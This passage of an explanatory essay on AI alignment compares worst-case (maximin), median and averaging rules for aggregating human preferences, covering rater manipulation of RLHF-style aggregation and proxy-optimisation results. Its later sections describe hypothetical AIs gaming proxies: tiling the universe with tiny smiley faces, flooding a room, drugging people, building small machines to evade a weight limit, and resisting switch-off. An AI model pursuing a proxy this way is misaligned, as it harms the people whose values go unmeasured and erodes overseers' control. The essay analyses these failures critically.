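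The theorem doesn't measure the lowest score, but the same case shows that a fixed dictator can be even worse by that standard. Nine of the ten raters get 0, when another answer would have given everyone nearly 1. Choosing the dictator at random provides some protection, as long as no score is negative. Each rater then gets their favourite with probability $1/k$. Since their favourite is at least as good for them as the maximin choice, each rater's expected score is at least $1/k$ of the maximin value, which is only a tenth with ten raters.

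On the street, by contrast, the loss never exceeds a factor of 2, however many people live there. Everyone prefers a nearer library to a further one in the same direction, which rules out the rankings that the voting theorem depends on.

### What a manipulator has to know

To prove that a rule isn't strategyproof, it's enough to find one situation where someone benefits from lying. A real liar may not know whether they're in that situation. The person at 10 needs to know where the leftmost neighbour lives to tell whether claiming 20 will help. If the neighbours are at 8 and 9 instead of 0 and 4, an honest report puts the library at 9, a walk of 1, while claiming 20 puts it at 14, a walk of 4.

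Rater 1 in the RLHF example needs to know much less. With only two answers, reporting a lower score for the answer rater 1 dislikes can never help it win, so this lie is safe whatever rater 2 reports.

Economists call a rule obviously manipulable if it tempts people to lie even when they know nothing about the others. This means that some lie improves either the worst or the best result a person could get, across everything the others might report. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (Psomas and Verma, 2022) applies this test to the division of indivisible items and proves that every rule that maximises the lowest utility is obviously manipulable, for any number of people and items.

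Ana and Ben each divide 10 points between a painting, a lamp and a stool, and Ana's honest points are 7, 2 and 1. If Ben puts all his points on the painting, maximin gives it to him and gives Ana the rest, which is worth 3 to her. But Ana could also put all her points on the painting. Then, if Ben has given any points to the lamp or the stool, the only way to keep both of them above 0 is to give Ana the painting. If he hasn't, one of them must end up with 0, and the result depends on how the rule breaks ties. If ties favour Ana, her lie guarantees her at least 7, while honesty could leave her with 3. If ties favour Ben, he has the incentive to lie instead.

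Lying can leave Ana worse off. If Ben only wants the stool, Ana gets both the painting and the lamp, worth 9, by being honest, but might get only the painting by lying. Still, if she is cautious and knows nothing about Ben, she has a good reason to lie. Giving everyone the same number of points doesn't prevent this. Maximising the *sum* of the points is less vulnerable, since Psomas and Verma find a rule that does so without being obviously manipulable when there are at least three people.

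Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024), in *Temporal Elections*, prove a matching result for groups that make a series of decisions. For example, suppose three friends are choosing restaurants for two meals, and each person's score is the number of meals they approve of. All three approve of the same restaurant for the first meal, but each wants a different one for the second. If everyone is honest, they all enjoy the first meal and one of them also gets their choice for the second. A friend who would have missed out on the second can pretend to dislike the first restaurant. The rule then has to give this person their choice for the second meal to keep their score above 0, so they enjoy both meals.

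That lie depends on what the other two want, but Elkind and colleagues also find one that doesn't. Two people choose between two restaurants for each of two meals. One of them would be happy with either restaurant for the first meal and has a favourite for the second. If she is honest and her companion wants only the other restaurant for the second meal, she enjoys just one meal. If she claims to like neither restaurant for the first meal, and ties are broken in her favour, she gets her favourite for the second whatever her companion reports. She still enjoys the first meal, so her worst case improves from one good meal to two.

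If everyone has to approve of at least one option in every round, and the rule breaks ties in a fixed order of people, choosing the outcome with the highest minimum is no longer obviously manipulable. This is only a partial fix, because the rule still isn't strategyproof, and someone who knows the others' preferences may be able to gain by lying. But forbidding blank reports is easy, and it prevents the lie that requires the least knowledge.

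Another approach is to guarantee each person some protection, whatever everyone else does. Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin study how strong this protection can be in *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators*. With three people and six options, for example, each person could strike out one option before one of the rest is drawn at random. Someone who strikes out their least favourite then faces, at worst, a draw between the second, third and fourth from the bottom of their list.

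Rationing vetoes also avoids the deadlock between $v$ and $-v$. Two people with opposite rankings of six options can each strike out two, which leaves the middle two for a coin toss. But this suits only small committees, because once there are at least as many people as options, the best possible guarantee is a uniformly random choice among all the options.

### Rules that make honesty safe

Some egalitarian rules are strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has an ideal amount and is worse off the further their share is above or below it. Suppose three people want 2, 6 and 10 units of something, but only 12 are available. The standard egalitarian rule sets a cap, gives anyone who asks for less than the cap what they ask for, and gives everyone else the cap. Here the cap is 5, and the shares are 2, 5 and 5. The person who wants 10 would still get 5 if they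 asked for 20. The person who wants 6 would get less than 5 if they asked for less than 5.

This works because preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. *Groupstrategyproofness of the Egalitarian Mechanism for Constrained Rationing Problems* (Chandramouli and Sethuraman, 2011) studies a more general version in which suppliers can send goods only to people they are linked to. It proves that even coalitions can't gain by misreporting their ideal amounts.

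In one version, though, where the rule has to meet every demand exactly, the proof covers one kind of lie but not lies about links, which suppliers can still gain from. For example, a supplier who would like to send one unit but has links to two people who each need one has to send two. By hiding one link, the supplier can send only one.

It also matters that the rule equalises the *amounts* people receive, which anyone can check, whereas a worst-case target equalises satisfaction, for which it relies on people's own reports.

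Single-peaked preferences alone don't prevent people from gaining by lying. The people on the street have such preferences, but under the midpoint rule one of them can still shift the midpoint by exaggerating. With the cap, asking for more than the cap changes nothing.

Wojtowicz and colleagues get a similar effect for AI by ignoring how strongly people feel. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and they settle each question the AI will face by a separate vote. The voting rule must never make an option less likely when votes move towards it. They prove that every such rule is strategyproof, since exaggerating a preference doesn't change which side a person votes for. One such rule draws a person at random for each question and follows their choice.

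In the two-rater example, this amounts to a coin toss between $a$ and $b$. Rater 1 gains nothing by pretending to hate humour. But rater 2's expected score is 7/16, slightly below the 1/2 that maximin would give if both raters were honest. The loss can be much larger when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random choice of this kind can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best average welfare. They didn't find that pattern in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers.

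Ignoring how strongly people feel creates a more basic problem for a worst-case target, which depends on that information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. A maximin rule should choose the first. But half the raters prefer each answer, and according to the survey, one comparison per rater can't reveal which answer an egalitarian rule should prefer. Designers can ask raters for more detailed reports, but that also gives raters more to misreport.

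### The pessimistic median

Designers who can't make a method exactly strategyproof can still limit how much anyone gains by misreporting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves such a limit for a method that tries to represent groups in proportion to their size, provided the groups' reports have reached an equilibrium. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a limit for their method, the pessimistic median, and it holds whatever the other raters report.

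1. For each rater, estimate the feature weights that best explain that rater's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the rater reported. More comparisons make the region smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median separately for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of picks to get a set of plausible medians.
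4. Score each policy by its lowest expected value across those medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Steps 4 and 5 form a worst-case target whose candidates are guesses about the median rater, so no single person can supply a candidate of their own. If three raters give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, and it stays 2 even if the third rater claims 300.

The guarantee requires that raters' scores are weighted sums of known features, and that their choices follow a standard statistical model in which people usually pick the answer they score higher. It also requires that the AI can adjust the average level of each feature without affecting the others. This last condition is strong, and it fails in the two-answer example, where more detail always comes with less humour.

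The condition matters because it reduces each feature to a choice between two values. If the AI can set a feature anywhere from −1 to 1, it will choose 1 when the median weight is positive and −1 when it is negative. Take a rater who wants more humour. If the median weight on humour is positive, they already have what they want. If it is negative, their weight is already above the median, so exaggerating it won't change the median. The method is therefore fully strategyproof when everyone's reported weights are known exactly.

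In practice it only has estimates, and an estimation error can flip a sign. This leaves a small incentive to lie. With probability at least $1-\delta$, rater $i$ can gain no more than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of raters and $n$ the number of comparisons per rater. $C$ is a constant, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when the rater's comparisons say little about some of the policies the AI might adopt. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit, if they are equally informative.

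Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the method falls short of the best average welfare. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of raters, $k$, grows. The other part is proportional to $k/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. For this part to shrink as well, $n$ has to grow faster than $k^2$. The bound doesn't contradict the $1/k$ theorem, because the theorem's proof uses cases where the AI can't adjust features independently.

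The proof that more raters help requires the median weight to approach the average weight as raters join, which is reasonable if opinions are spread symmetrically but wrong if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give humour a weight of −1 and 40% give it +2. The average is +0.2, so more humour would raise average welfare. But the median stays at −1 however many people join, so the method removes as much humour as it can.

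The median also fails to protect the rater who would lose most, which is the main attraction of a worst-case target. Suppose three raters give a feature weights of 1, 1 and −10. The median is positive, so the AI sets the feature to its maximum, and the raters score 1, 1 and −10. A worst-case target would have left the feature at 0. The median is the same whether the third rater is exaggerating or would really lose that much.

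## Proofs about concerns missing from the list

Honest reporting can't protect a concern that has no candidate. The omission may also be hard to notice, because designers tend to judge a goal by the ways they can think of to achieve it.

In 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing its sensory data. He expected this goal to produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could achieve larger gains by building a device that encrypts long streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the AI received the key, which would let it compress all of the data into a very short description.

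Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, from a reference site on AI alignment, uses this example to define its title. A programmer gives the AI a goal $U$ but really cares about $V$. Of the policies the programmer thinks of, $\pi_1$ scores best on $U$ and also does well on $V$. But the AI searches a larger set, which contains a policy $\pi_0$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1]$$

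and $\pi_0$ does little for $V$ or harms it. The same thing can happen if $U$ is the lowest score on a list, as with the option $x_4$ that scored 4 on both candidates and destroyed something neither measured.

### Why a strong search ends at extremes

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* argues that the best-scoring unforeseen policies will usually be extreme. When Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, Yudkowsky answered that a powerful AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. A fixed amount of matter makes more faces if each face is smaller, so an AI scored only on the number of faces would make them as small as possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, made the general point that a system optimising some variables will often set the others to extreme values.

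Giving an AI a more modest goal doesn't reliably prevent bad outcomes. Suppose an AI scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets might succeed with probability 99.9%. The AI can raise this to 99.99% by building machines that keep refilling the cauldron, which flood the room. If the designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build small machines that build the larger ones.

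The designers could instead accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the room also passes that test, so the result depends on how the AI chooses among acceptable plans. For example, if one of its subroutines selects for plans that take up less disk space, the AI might choose to flood the room.

Arbital lists three main ways to avoid this problem: a goal that covers everything people care about, an AI that doesn't search so hard, or an AI that avoids large effects of any kind. For a worst-case target, the first requires a complete list of concerns.

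### Adding a candidate after each failure

Designers could try to complete the list by adding a candidate whenever something goes wrong. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how this might go for an AI that maximises human happiness. The AI starts by telling jokes and helping with the rubbish. As it gets smarter, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalise a list of drugs. It then plans to invent a new drug, build a separate machine that administers heroin, pay humans to administer it, and advertise it. After each patch, the AI behaves well until it finds another option close to the last one. Eventually it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and it finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates.

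Taking the minimum would make each patch stronger, because no amount of happiness could offset a negative score on the new candidate. But that candidate would still rule out only the problems it measures, and the AI would move to the best remaining option.

The argument holds only if the AI is searching for whatever achieves its goal, there are too many options for anyone to check them all, and the goal is an imperfect description of what people value. The second condition fails in noughts and crosses, where a ban on the central square is enough because anyone can check the other eight.

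Paul, a commenter on the article, agrees that such patching looks bound to fail, but doubts that reasonable people would build AI this way. That doubt seems fair for a target of maximising happiness with a list of exceptions. It is less reassuring for worst-case targets, which some researchers propose because they can't write down a single correct goal.

A better approach might be to treat each patch as evidence about what else matters, as Armstrong (2019) suggests in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*. In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses a point for every turn it takes. When its designers add a penalty of 100 points for running over a baby, it avoids the baby but crushes some vases. If the robot instead infers from past examples that people value about one in six kinds of object, and value each of those a tenth as much as the baby,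 it expects to lose $10/6$ points for every unfamiliar object it crushes. A short detour is then worthwhile.

The robot could also correct for human overconfidence. If people raise their estimate from one in twelve to one in nine to one in six, and the true figure is one in three, the robot may infer that their estimates are still too low and use one in three immediately.

Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how the AI would discover an error to which its designers had assigned zero probability. For example, they might have made it certain that some kind of computation is neither good nor bad, when in fact it is terrible. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was underdeveloped. The vases are an easier case, because the robot can see them and only has to learn whether people care about them.

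### What happens to features nobody mentions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of Russell's point. In their model, $L$ features describe the world, and people's true utility increases with each of them. Every feature has a lower bound, and raising any feature uses more of a limited shared resource. The AI's proxy depends on only some of the features and increases with each of those.

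Their theorem is that if the AI's optimisation settles at a final state, every feature omitted from the proxy is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose an omitted feature is still above its bound. The AI can lower it slightly, which leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some budget. It can then use that budget to increase a feature the proxy includes. This raises the proxy, so the state wasn't final.

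Their main example is a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four features can't add up to more than 100. If no feature can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 for each of those and 0 for the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell, whichever two features the proxy used.

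The theorem doesn't directly cover a minimum, because raising one listed feature may leave the lowest score where it was. The following extension isn't in the paper, but it needs only a small change to the proof. Suppose there are finitely many candidates, and each depends only on listed features, never falls when one of them rises, and always rises when all of them do. If an unlisted feature $k$ is above its lower bound in state $s$, the AI can lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and spend the freed budget on *all* the listed features, raising each by some $\delta > 0$. Every candidate's score rises, so the minimum rises too:

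$$\min_i v_i\Big(s - \varepsilon e_k + \delta \sum_{j\ \text{listed}} e_j\Big)\ >\ \min_i v_i(s)$$

Here $e_k$ is one unit of feature $k$. Any state chosen by maximin therefore leaves nothing to unlisted features. Randomising doesn't change this, because the AI can make the same improvement in every state its lottery might produce.

Suppose there are three features, $x$, $y$ and $z$, none of which can go below zero, with a budget of

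$$x^2 + y^2 + z^2 \leq 300$$

People care equally about $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the world starts in the balanced state (10, 10, 10). The list contains only $x$ and $y$. Maximin sets $z$ to 0 and splits the budget equally between the other two, so each becomes $\sqrt{150}$, or about 12.2. Maximising the average of $x$ and $y$ gives the same result. The total of all three falls from 30 to 24.5.

The status quo baseline doesn't catch this, because the AI's plan scores about 2.2 above doing nothing on both candidates.

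The minimum does affect the features on the list. If $y$ takes more resources to increase, so that the constraint is $x^2 + 4y^2 + z^2 \leq 300$, the two rules give different values for those features.

| What the AI maximises | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of $x$ and $y$ | 15.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Lowest of $x$ and $y$ | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0 |

The minimum protects $y$ from $x$, but neither rule leaves anything for $z$.

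Adding $z$ to the list fixes the original example, since maximin then stays at (10, 10, 10). But suppose there is a fourth feature, $w$, and the squares of the four features can add up to at most 400. With only $x$ and $y$ on the list, the AI chooses (14.1, 14.1, 0, 0). Once the designers notice the loss of $z$ and add it, the AI chooses (11.5, 11.5, 11.5, 0). The sum of the features rises from 28.3 to 34.6, so adding $z$ helped, but $w$ is still at its minimum.

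The extension also assumes that all the candidates can increase at the same time. They can't if the list contains both $v$ and $-v$, but the resulting deadlock at least leaves the unlisted features unchanged.

### When the loss makes things worse overall

Driving a feature to its lower bound may do little harm if the bound isn't very low or people don't care much about the feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. In their model, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction will either exceed the budget or reduce true utility below a given level. They prove that under this condition, true utility can end up as low as you like if the lower bound of some unmentioned feature is low enough.

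Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. In one example, true utility is $x + y$, the budget is $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$, neither feature can go below 0, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Compactness holds, but if the world starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, the AI moves it to about (4.25, 0), which is slightly better. The lower bound prevents real harm. If $y$ could fall to −10, the AI would lower it that far to gain only another 0.07 of $x$, and true utility would fall to about −5.7.

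Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth passes the same total through an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, even though the curve doesn't change which states are better than others and the proxy still leads to the wrong corner.

Neth proposes two replacements.

- **Minimal Balance:** every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one unmentioned feature above its lower bound.
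- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state where that feature is at its lower bound is worse than today.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy can't reach the best state. Actual Balance is stronger because it implies that the AI eventually makes the world worse than if it had done nothing. Actual Balance also depends only on which states are better than others, so it avoids the problem of choosing units.

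Both conditions hold in the three-feature example if the world starts at (10, 10, 10). If it starts at (8, 8, 3) instead, the total is 19, and losing $z$ raises it to 24.5. Actual Balance then fails, and people are better off by that measure. But if they care about the *lowest* of the three features instead of the total, they are worse off, because the lowest value falls from 3 to 0. An incomplete list can therefore do more harm to people who choose a worst-case target because they care about the lowest feature.

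Actual Balance seems plausible for many things people value, such as freedom, but nobody can verify it for a concern they haven't identified. Neth also notes that the theorem describes only the long run and doesn't establish how soon the harm arrives. Using several proxies doesn't remove the problem, because "even a set of proxies can miss out on features which matter" if nobody can measure them.

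### Holding things fixed or changing the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest making the AI hold every unmentioned feature constant. If the three features start at (9, 9, 9), the AI can use the spare budget to raise $x$ and $y$ to about 10.5 while $z$ stays at 9. The total rises from 27 to 29.9, close to the maximum of 30. But the AI has to be able to identify the features it mustn't change, and a presumably long list of unknown features is hard to hold constant.

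The other option is to update the goal as the world changes. If the AI may destroy any amount of an unmentioned feature for a negligible gain, people who want the best worst case should switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the AI wastes nothing, holds unmentioned features fixed, and always works on the two features whose current values are most out of balance. Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ start at 15, 5 and 7.1. The AI first trades $x$ for $y$ until both are 11.2, which raises the total from 27.1 to 29.4. It then trades one of them for $z$, and repeating this process converges on the best state.

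Neth replies that this requires people to measure every feature and know how much each one matters at every stage, in which case they hardly need a proxy. A more modest rule is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse. This needs less information, but some harms appear late, and the rule only works if the AI lets people switch it off.

### Complete lists with the wrong trade-offs

A complete list may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every feature people care about but weigh the features differently than people do. A state is efficient if no feature can be raised without lowering another. The paper proves that when the range of possible states is bounded, such a proxy can lead to a result as bad as the worst efficient state. In its example, an AI that runs a restaurant values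 both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but can still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

A worst-case target has a similar weakness if one candidate uses the wrong unit. Suppose all three features are on the list, but the third candidate is $10z$ instead of $z$. Maximin then makes $x$, $y$ and $10z$ equal, at about 12.2, so $z$ falls to about 1.2, which is barely better than leaving it off the list.

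Cross and colleagues show only that harmful proxies exist. To say how likely they are, we'd need to know which proxies training tends to produce.

### Hedging over a thousand possible values

Designers may know roughly how much they've missed without knowing what it is. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong imagines 1,005 variables that people might care about. They definitely care about five of them. They also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the AI doesn't know which 100. Every variable starts at 0 and can't go lower. The AI has a budget of 1,000, and investing $m$ in an ordinary variable raises it to $\sqrt{m}$.

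An AI that maximises the average of the five known variables puts 200 into each, raising each to about 14, and ignores everything else. Armstrong instead defines the goal as the lowest value among all 105 variables that people care about. The AI can't calculate this number, but it can calculate its expected value.

Between 1 and 99 of the 1,000 uncertain variables are "stiff", meaning that they are much more expensive to raise. At least one ordinary uncertain variable must matter, because fewer than 100 are stiff. The AI has no reason to favour any particular ordinary variable, so it raises them all to the same value, $a$, along with the five known ones. It raises the stiff ones to some value $b$, no higher than $a$. If $p$ is the chance that people care about none of the stiff variables, the expected minimum is

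$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Armstrong describes stiff variables as needing 40 times more investment, but the reported results fit a figure of 1,600 times. A stiff variable would need that much if a given investment raised it by only 1/40 as much as other variables. Under that assumption, the best choices are as follows.

| Stiff variables | Chance that none matters | Value of ordinary variables | Value of stiff variables | Expected minimum |
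|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 1.4% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With one stiff variable, the AI mostly gambles that people don't care about it. With 40, they almost certainly care about at least one, so the AI raises all 1,005 variables equally. (If the cost really were only 40 times higher, it would do this from the first stiff variable onwards.)

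This caution comes from an expected minimum, for which the AI finds the lowest score in each possible case and then averages over the cases. A worst-case target instead uses the minimum expected score, which is the lowest of the candidates' average scores. In the two-candidate table at the start, a coin toss between $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a minimum expected score of 3 but an expected minimum of only 1, because one candidate always ends up with 1.

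The two rules also treat uncertainty about values differently. If each of the 1,005 variables were a candidate, a worst-case target would ignore the 90% chance that a lone stiff variable doesn't matter. It would spend most of the budget on that variable, and everything would end up at about 0.62. An expected minimum uses the probability, so it can take the gamble. (Whether designers should use such probabilities is part of a wider dispute about averages and minima.)

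### Who writes the thousand

Armstrong acknowledges that someone has to supply the 1,000 variables. These variables also all go in one direction, but people might care about something without the AI knowing whether they want more or less of it. Listing both possibilities as candidates would bring back the deadlock between $v$ and $-v$. One suggestion is to have the AI study human minds to find more variables, but Armstrong says this may be difficult. A later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, concedes that the problem "will always remain if we miss some of the key variables".

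The model also understates how harmful an omission can be. An unlisted variable stays at its starting value of 0 because the AI can't lower it. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the AI can take resources away from something people already have. A commenter asked about agents who divert the AI's resources to their own ends, and Armstrong replied that his model doesn't really deal with them.

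Even if designers could eventually identify every concern, they might not be able to describe them all. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures how many bits of information about people's true preferences an AI's objective contains. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large number of bits. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal, for example, might rearrange the world. An incompetent AI is safe under these conditions, since a robot with an untrained neural network just falls over.

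This result applies to an AI that maximises the expected value of one fixed function of the outcome. Armstrong's expected minimum is such a function. A worst-case target doesn't quite fit, because the candidate with the lowest expected score can differ between policies. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much information a worst-case target needs, though taking a minimum doesn't supply the missing facts.

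Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. In the three-feature example that starts at (9, 9, 9), the right limit would stop the AI once $x$ and $y$ reach about 10.5, before it cuts into $z$. Choosing that limit requires some idea of what is happening to $z$.

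## Arguments over whether to average the candidates or take the minimum

A minimum ignores probabilities, so a candidate that designers consider almost certainly wrong can determine the result as easily as one they think is probably right. In 2021, Armstrong argued that designers should usually average the candidates' scores, weighted by probability, instead of taking the lowest. He had already used such probabilities in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* to hedge across 1,005 variables.

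### An average and a minimum over the same candidates

Armstrong sorts the things people might care about into three classes. Variables in $V_1$ are valuable, and more of one can make up for less of another. Those in $V_2$, such as the existence of conscious minds, are necessary, and if one is missing, everything in $V_1$ is worthless. Those in $V_3$ are disastrous if they go negative, as with suffering.

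The AI has $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ variables in these classes. It knows that only $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ of them really belong there, but not which ones. A guess $\sigma$ picks that many from each class, and if the guess is right, people's utility is

$$U_\sigma = \Big(\sum_{v \in \sigma_1} v\Big)\prod_{v \in \sigma_2} H(v)\ -\ \sum_{v \in \sigma_3} e^{-v}$$

where $H(v)$ is 1 if $v$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The exponential makes disasters expensive: a $V_3$ variable costs 1 point at zero and about 22,000 points at −10. Each guess gives one candidate, and the AI can combine them in two ways:

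$$U = \frac{\sum_\sigma U_\sigma}{\binom{N_1}{n_1}\binom{N_2}{n_2}\binom{N_3}{n_3}} \qquad\qquad \mu = \min_\sigma U_\sigma$$

The average $U$ and the minimum $\mu$ treat disasters much alike, except that $U$ multiplies the penalty by $n_3/N_3$, the chance that the variable matters. They differ most on necessary variables. If one $V_2$ variable drops below zero and the rest are positive, $U$ loses a fraction $n_2/N_2$ of what it gets from $V_1$, while $\mu$ loses all of it. Armstrong imagines a trillion trillion variables of which exactly one is necessary, and an AI maximising $\mu$ acts as if they all were.

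Taking the minimum can sacrifice a great deal of value. Suppose any of 100 variables might be necessary but only one is, and one of the 100, $a$, is already below zero. The valuable variables add up to 1,000. An AI that maximizes the minimum can cut that total to 1 in return for a one-in-a-million chance of raising $a$ above zero.

| | Leave things alone | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected $U$ | 990 | 0.99 |
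| Expected $\mu$ | 0 | 0.000001 |

An AI that maximises $\mu$ would take the gamble even if the total started at a billion. So there is no limit to how much value it would give up for a tiny chance of raising one low score.

A worst-case target makes the same choice on these numbers. The status quo baseline prevents this trade, because every candidate that doesn't need $a$ would fall 999 points below inaction. But it doesn't stop the AI from passing up gains. If one plan adds a million points on every candidate but one, where it adds nothing, and another adds a millionth of a point on all of them, the AI picks the second.

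Armstrong claims that any good reason for taking a minimum can be incorporated into the average. Someone who fears that averaging will cause some problem can ask how bad the problem would be and what they'd give up to avoid it, then put the answers into the utility function. If someone proved a theorem that a minimum limits certain losses, designers could use it to build a better average.

He says that he hasn't fully proved this, and that the comparison was a bit unfair because he built $U$ with care but simply took a minimum over the same functions. He also allows that a crude rule like the minimum might be safer in practice if people are too clever when they try to write down everything they know about their values. This concession seems important to me for engineering, because $U$ is sensitive to some mistakes. Getting $n_1$, $n_2$ or $n_3$ wrong only rescales parts of $U$, but if designers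 forget that a variable is necessary, the AI may sacrifice that variable and reduce everything in $V_1$ to nothing.

### An opponent who chooses the truth

One commenter replied that an opponent may have chosen which candidate is true. For example, a driver may have to cross ground where an enemy has laid a few landmines, some of them duds. If the driver can predict where the enemy put them, averaging works well. If not, the driver should expect the worst arrangement, since the enemy was looking for it. Expecting the worst is much closer to maximising $\mu$ than to maximising $U$.

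Suppose an enemy can place one mine on either of two roads. The mine destroys a passing vehicle 90% of the time on the narrow north road and 30% of the time on the wide south road. A driver who considers both positions equally likely expects a 45% risk in the north and 15% in the south, so always goes south. An enemy who anticipates this puts the mine there, and the real risk is 30%.

Suppose the driver instead goes north with probability $q$. The risk is $0.9q$ if the mine is in the north and $0.3(1-q)$ if it is in the south. These are equal at $q = 1/4$, which gives a risk of 22.5% wherever the mine is. Every other value of $q$ has a higher worst-case risk, so this mixture is optimal under a worst-case target with two candidates, one for each position of the mine.

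Armstrong's claim is still partly right, because knowing that there is an enemy is also information. The enemy's best plan is to mine the north road a quarter of the time, and a driver who believes this calculates the correct risk of 22.5%. But given that belief, both roads look equally good, so averaging gives the driver no reason to randomise, and an enemy could exploit a driver who always went south.

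Taking the minimum has a drawback here too. According to a Microsoft research page on games, the minimax strategy assumes a perfect opponent and may not take full advantage of mistakes. If a careless enemy mines the north road 80% of the time, always going south carries a risk of only 6%, while the minimax mixture still carries a risk of 22.5%.

The reply also depends on a fixed list of places where mines can go, which the landscape determines and the enemy only chooses from. If the driver instead builds the list from informants' reports, the enemy can plant a false report of a mine on the south road that is certain to go off. The best mixture under maximin is then to go north 53% of the time, so the enemy puts the real mine on the north road and the risk rises from 22.5% to 47%. A false report of certain destruction on both roads would keep the vehicle at home without a real mine.

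The possibility that an opponent picks the truth from a fixed list is therefore a reason to use maximin, but not if the opponent also writes the list, which is a reason to avoid it. Suppose a driver averages instead, assigns some probability to the first false report being true, and splits the rest equally between the two real possibilities. The driver keeps going south unless the probability assigned to the false report is above 23%.

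For human values, it's easier to imagine an opponent who tampers with the list of candidates, which plenty of people might want to do, than one who could arrange for humanity to hold whichever values the AI serves worst.

### Whether averaging is enough

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people value once someone optimises for it. Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), asks why averaging should prevent this. If a slightly wrong utility function is dangerous to optimise, a weighted average of many such functions should be dangerous too, because it is also slightly wrong. It may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but that is only a difference of degree.

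If an AI maximizes the weighted average of the candidate functions, a true function with a weight of 40% won't necessarily get 40% of the resources, and may get none. Suppose one plan scores 1 on the true function and 0 on all the others, and another plan does the reverse. Their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the AI picks the second plan, which scores 0 on the true function. Demski says that in the worst case, a candidate needs more than half the weight to be sure of any consideration.

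Armstrong answered that this holds only if the true utility rises roughly in proportion to resources. If people lose a great deal when something important runs out, the AI will usually protect it. Suppose two candidates with weights of 40% and 60% share one unit of resources. If each candidate's score equals its share, the weighted average is highest when the 60% candidate gets everything. If each score is the square root of the share, the average is highest when the 40% candidate gets 31% of the resources and scores 0.55.

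Demski agreed that some such assumption is necessary, but he wasn't sure that this was the right one. He thought it more promising to assume that the plausible candidates would mostly agree, because they would all be attempts to explain the same evidence about people. But they would agree most about plans similar to those that people had already judged. Unusual plans are far more numerous, and the AI may well find one that most candidates score extremely highly and one candidate scores as terrible, in which case the high scores outweigh the low one in the average.

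Another commenter expected the AI to ask people about any plan on which the candidates disagreed. That would help, but Demski replied that an AI won't spend unlimited resources on getting information. Eventually it will have candidates that its available evidence can't distinguish, and it will optimise their average as hard as it can.

Averaging also usually assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses, the same demanding assumption behind the worst-case guarantee. Armstrong responded by defining people's values as the output of a process for working them out, and by using a set of possible values so large that it must include the right one. Demski preferred methods that don't need this assumption, partly because people may not have an exact utility function for the set to contain.

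A commenter suggested a weaker requirement, that at least one candidate must veto each plan that people's true preferences would veto. This is enough for a worst-case target with a status quo baseline, because any policy truly worse than inaction would score below 0 on at least one candidate, so the AI would prefer doing nothing. It isn't enough for an average, which doesn't give any candidate a veto.

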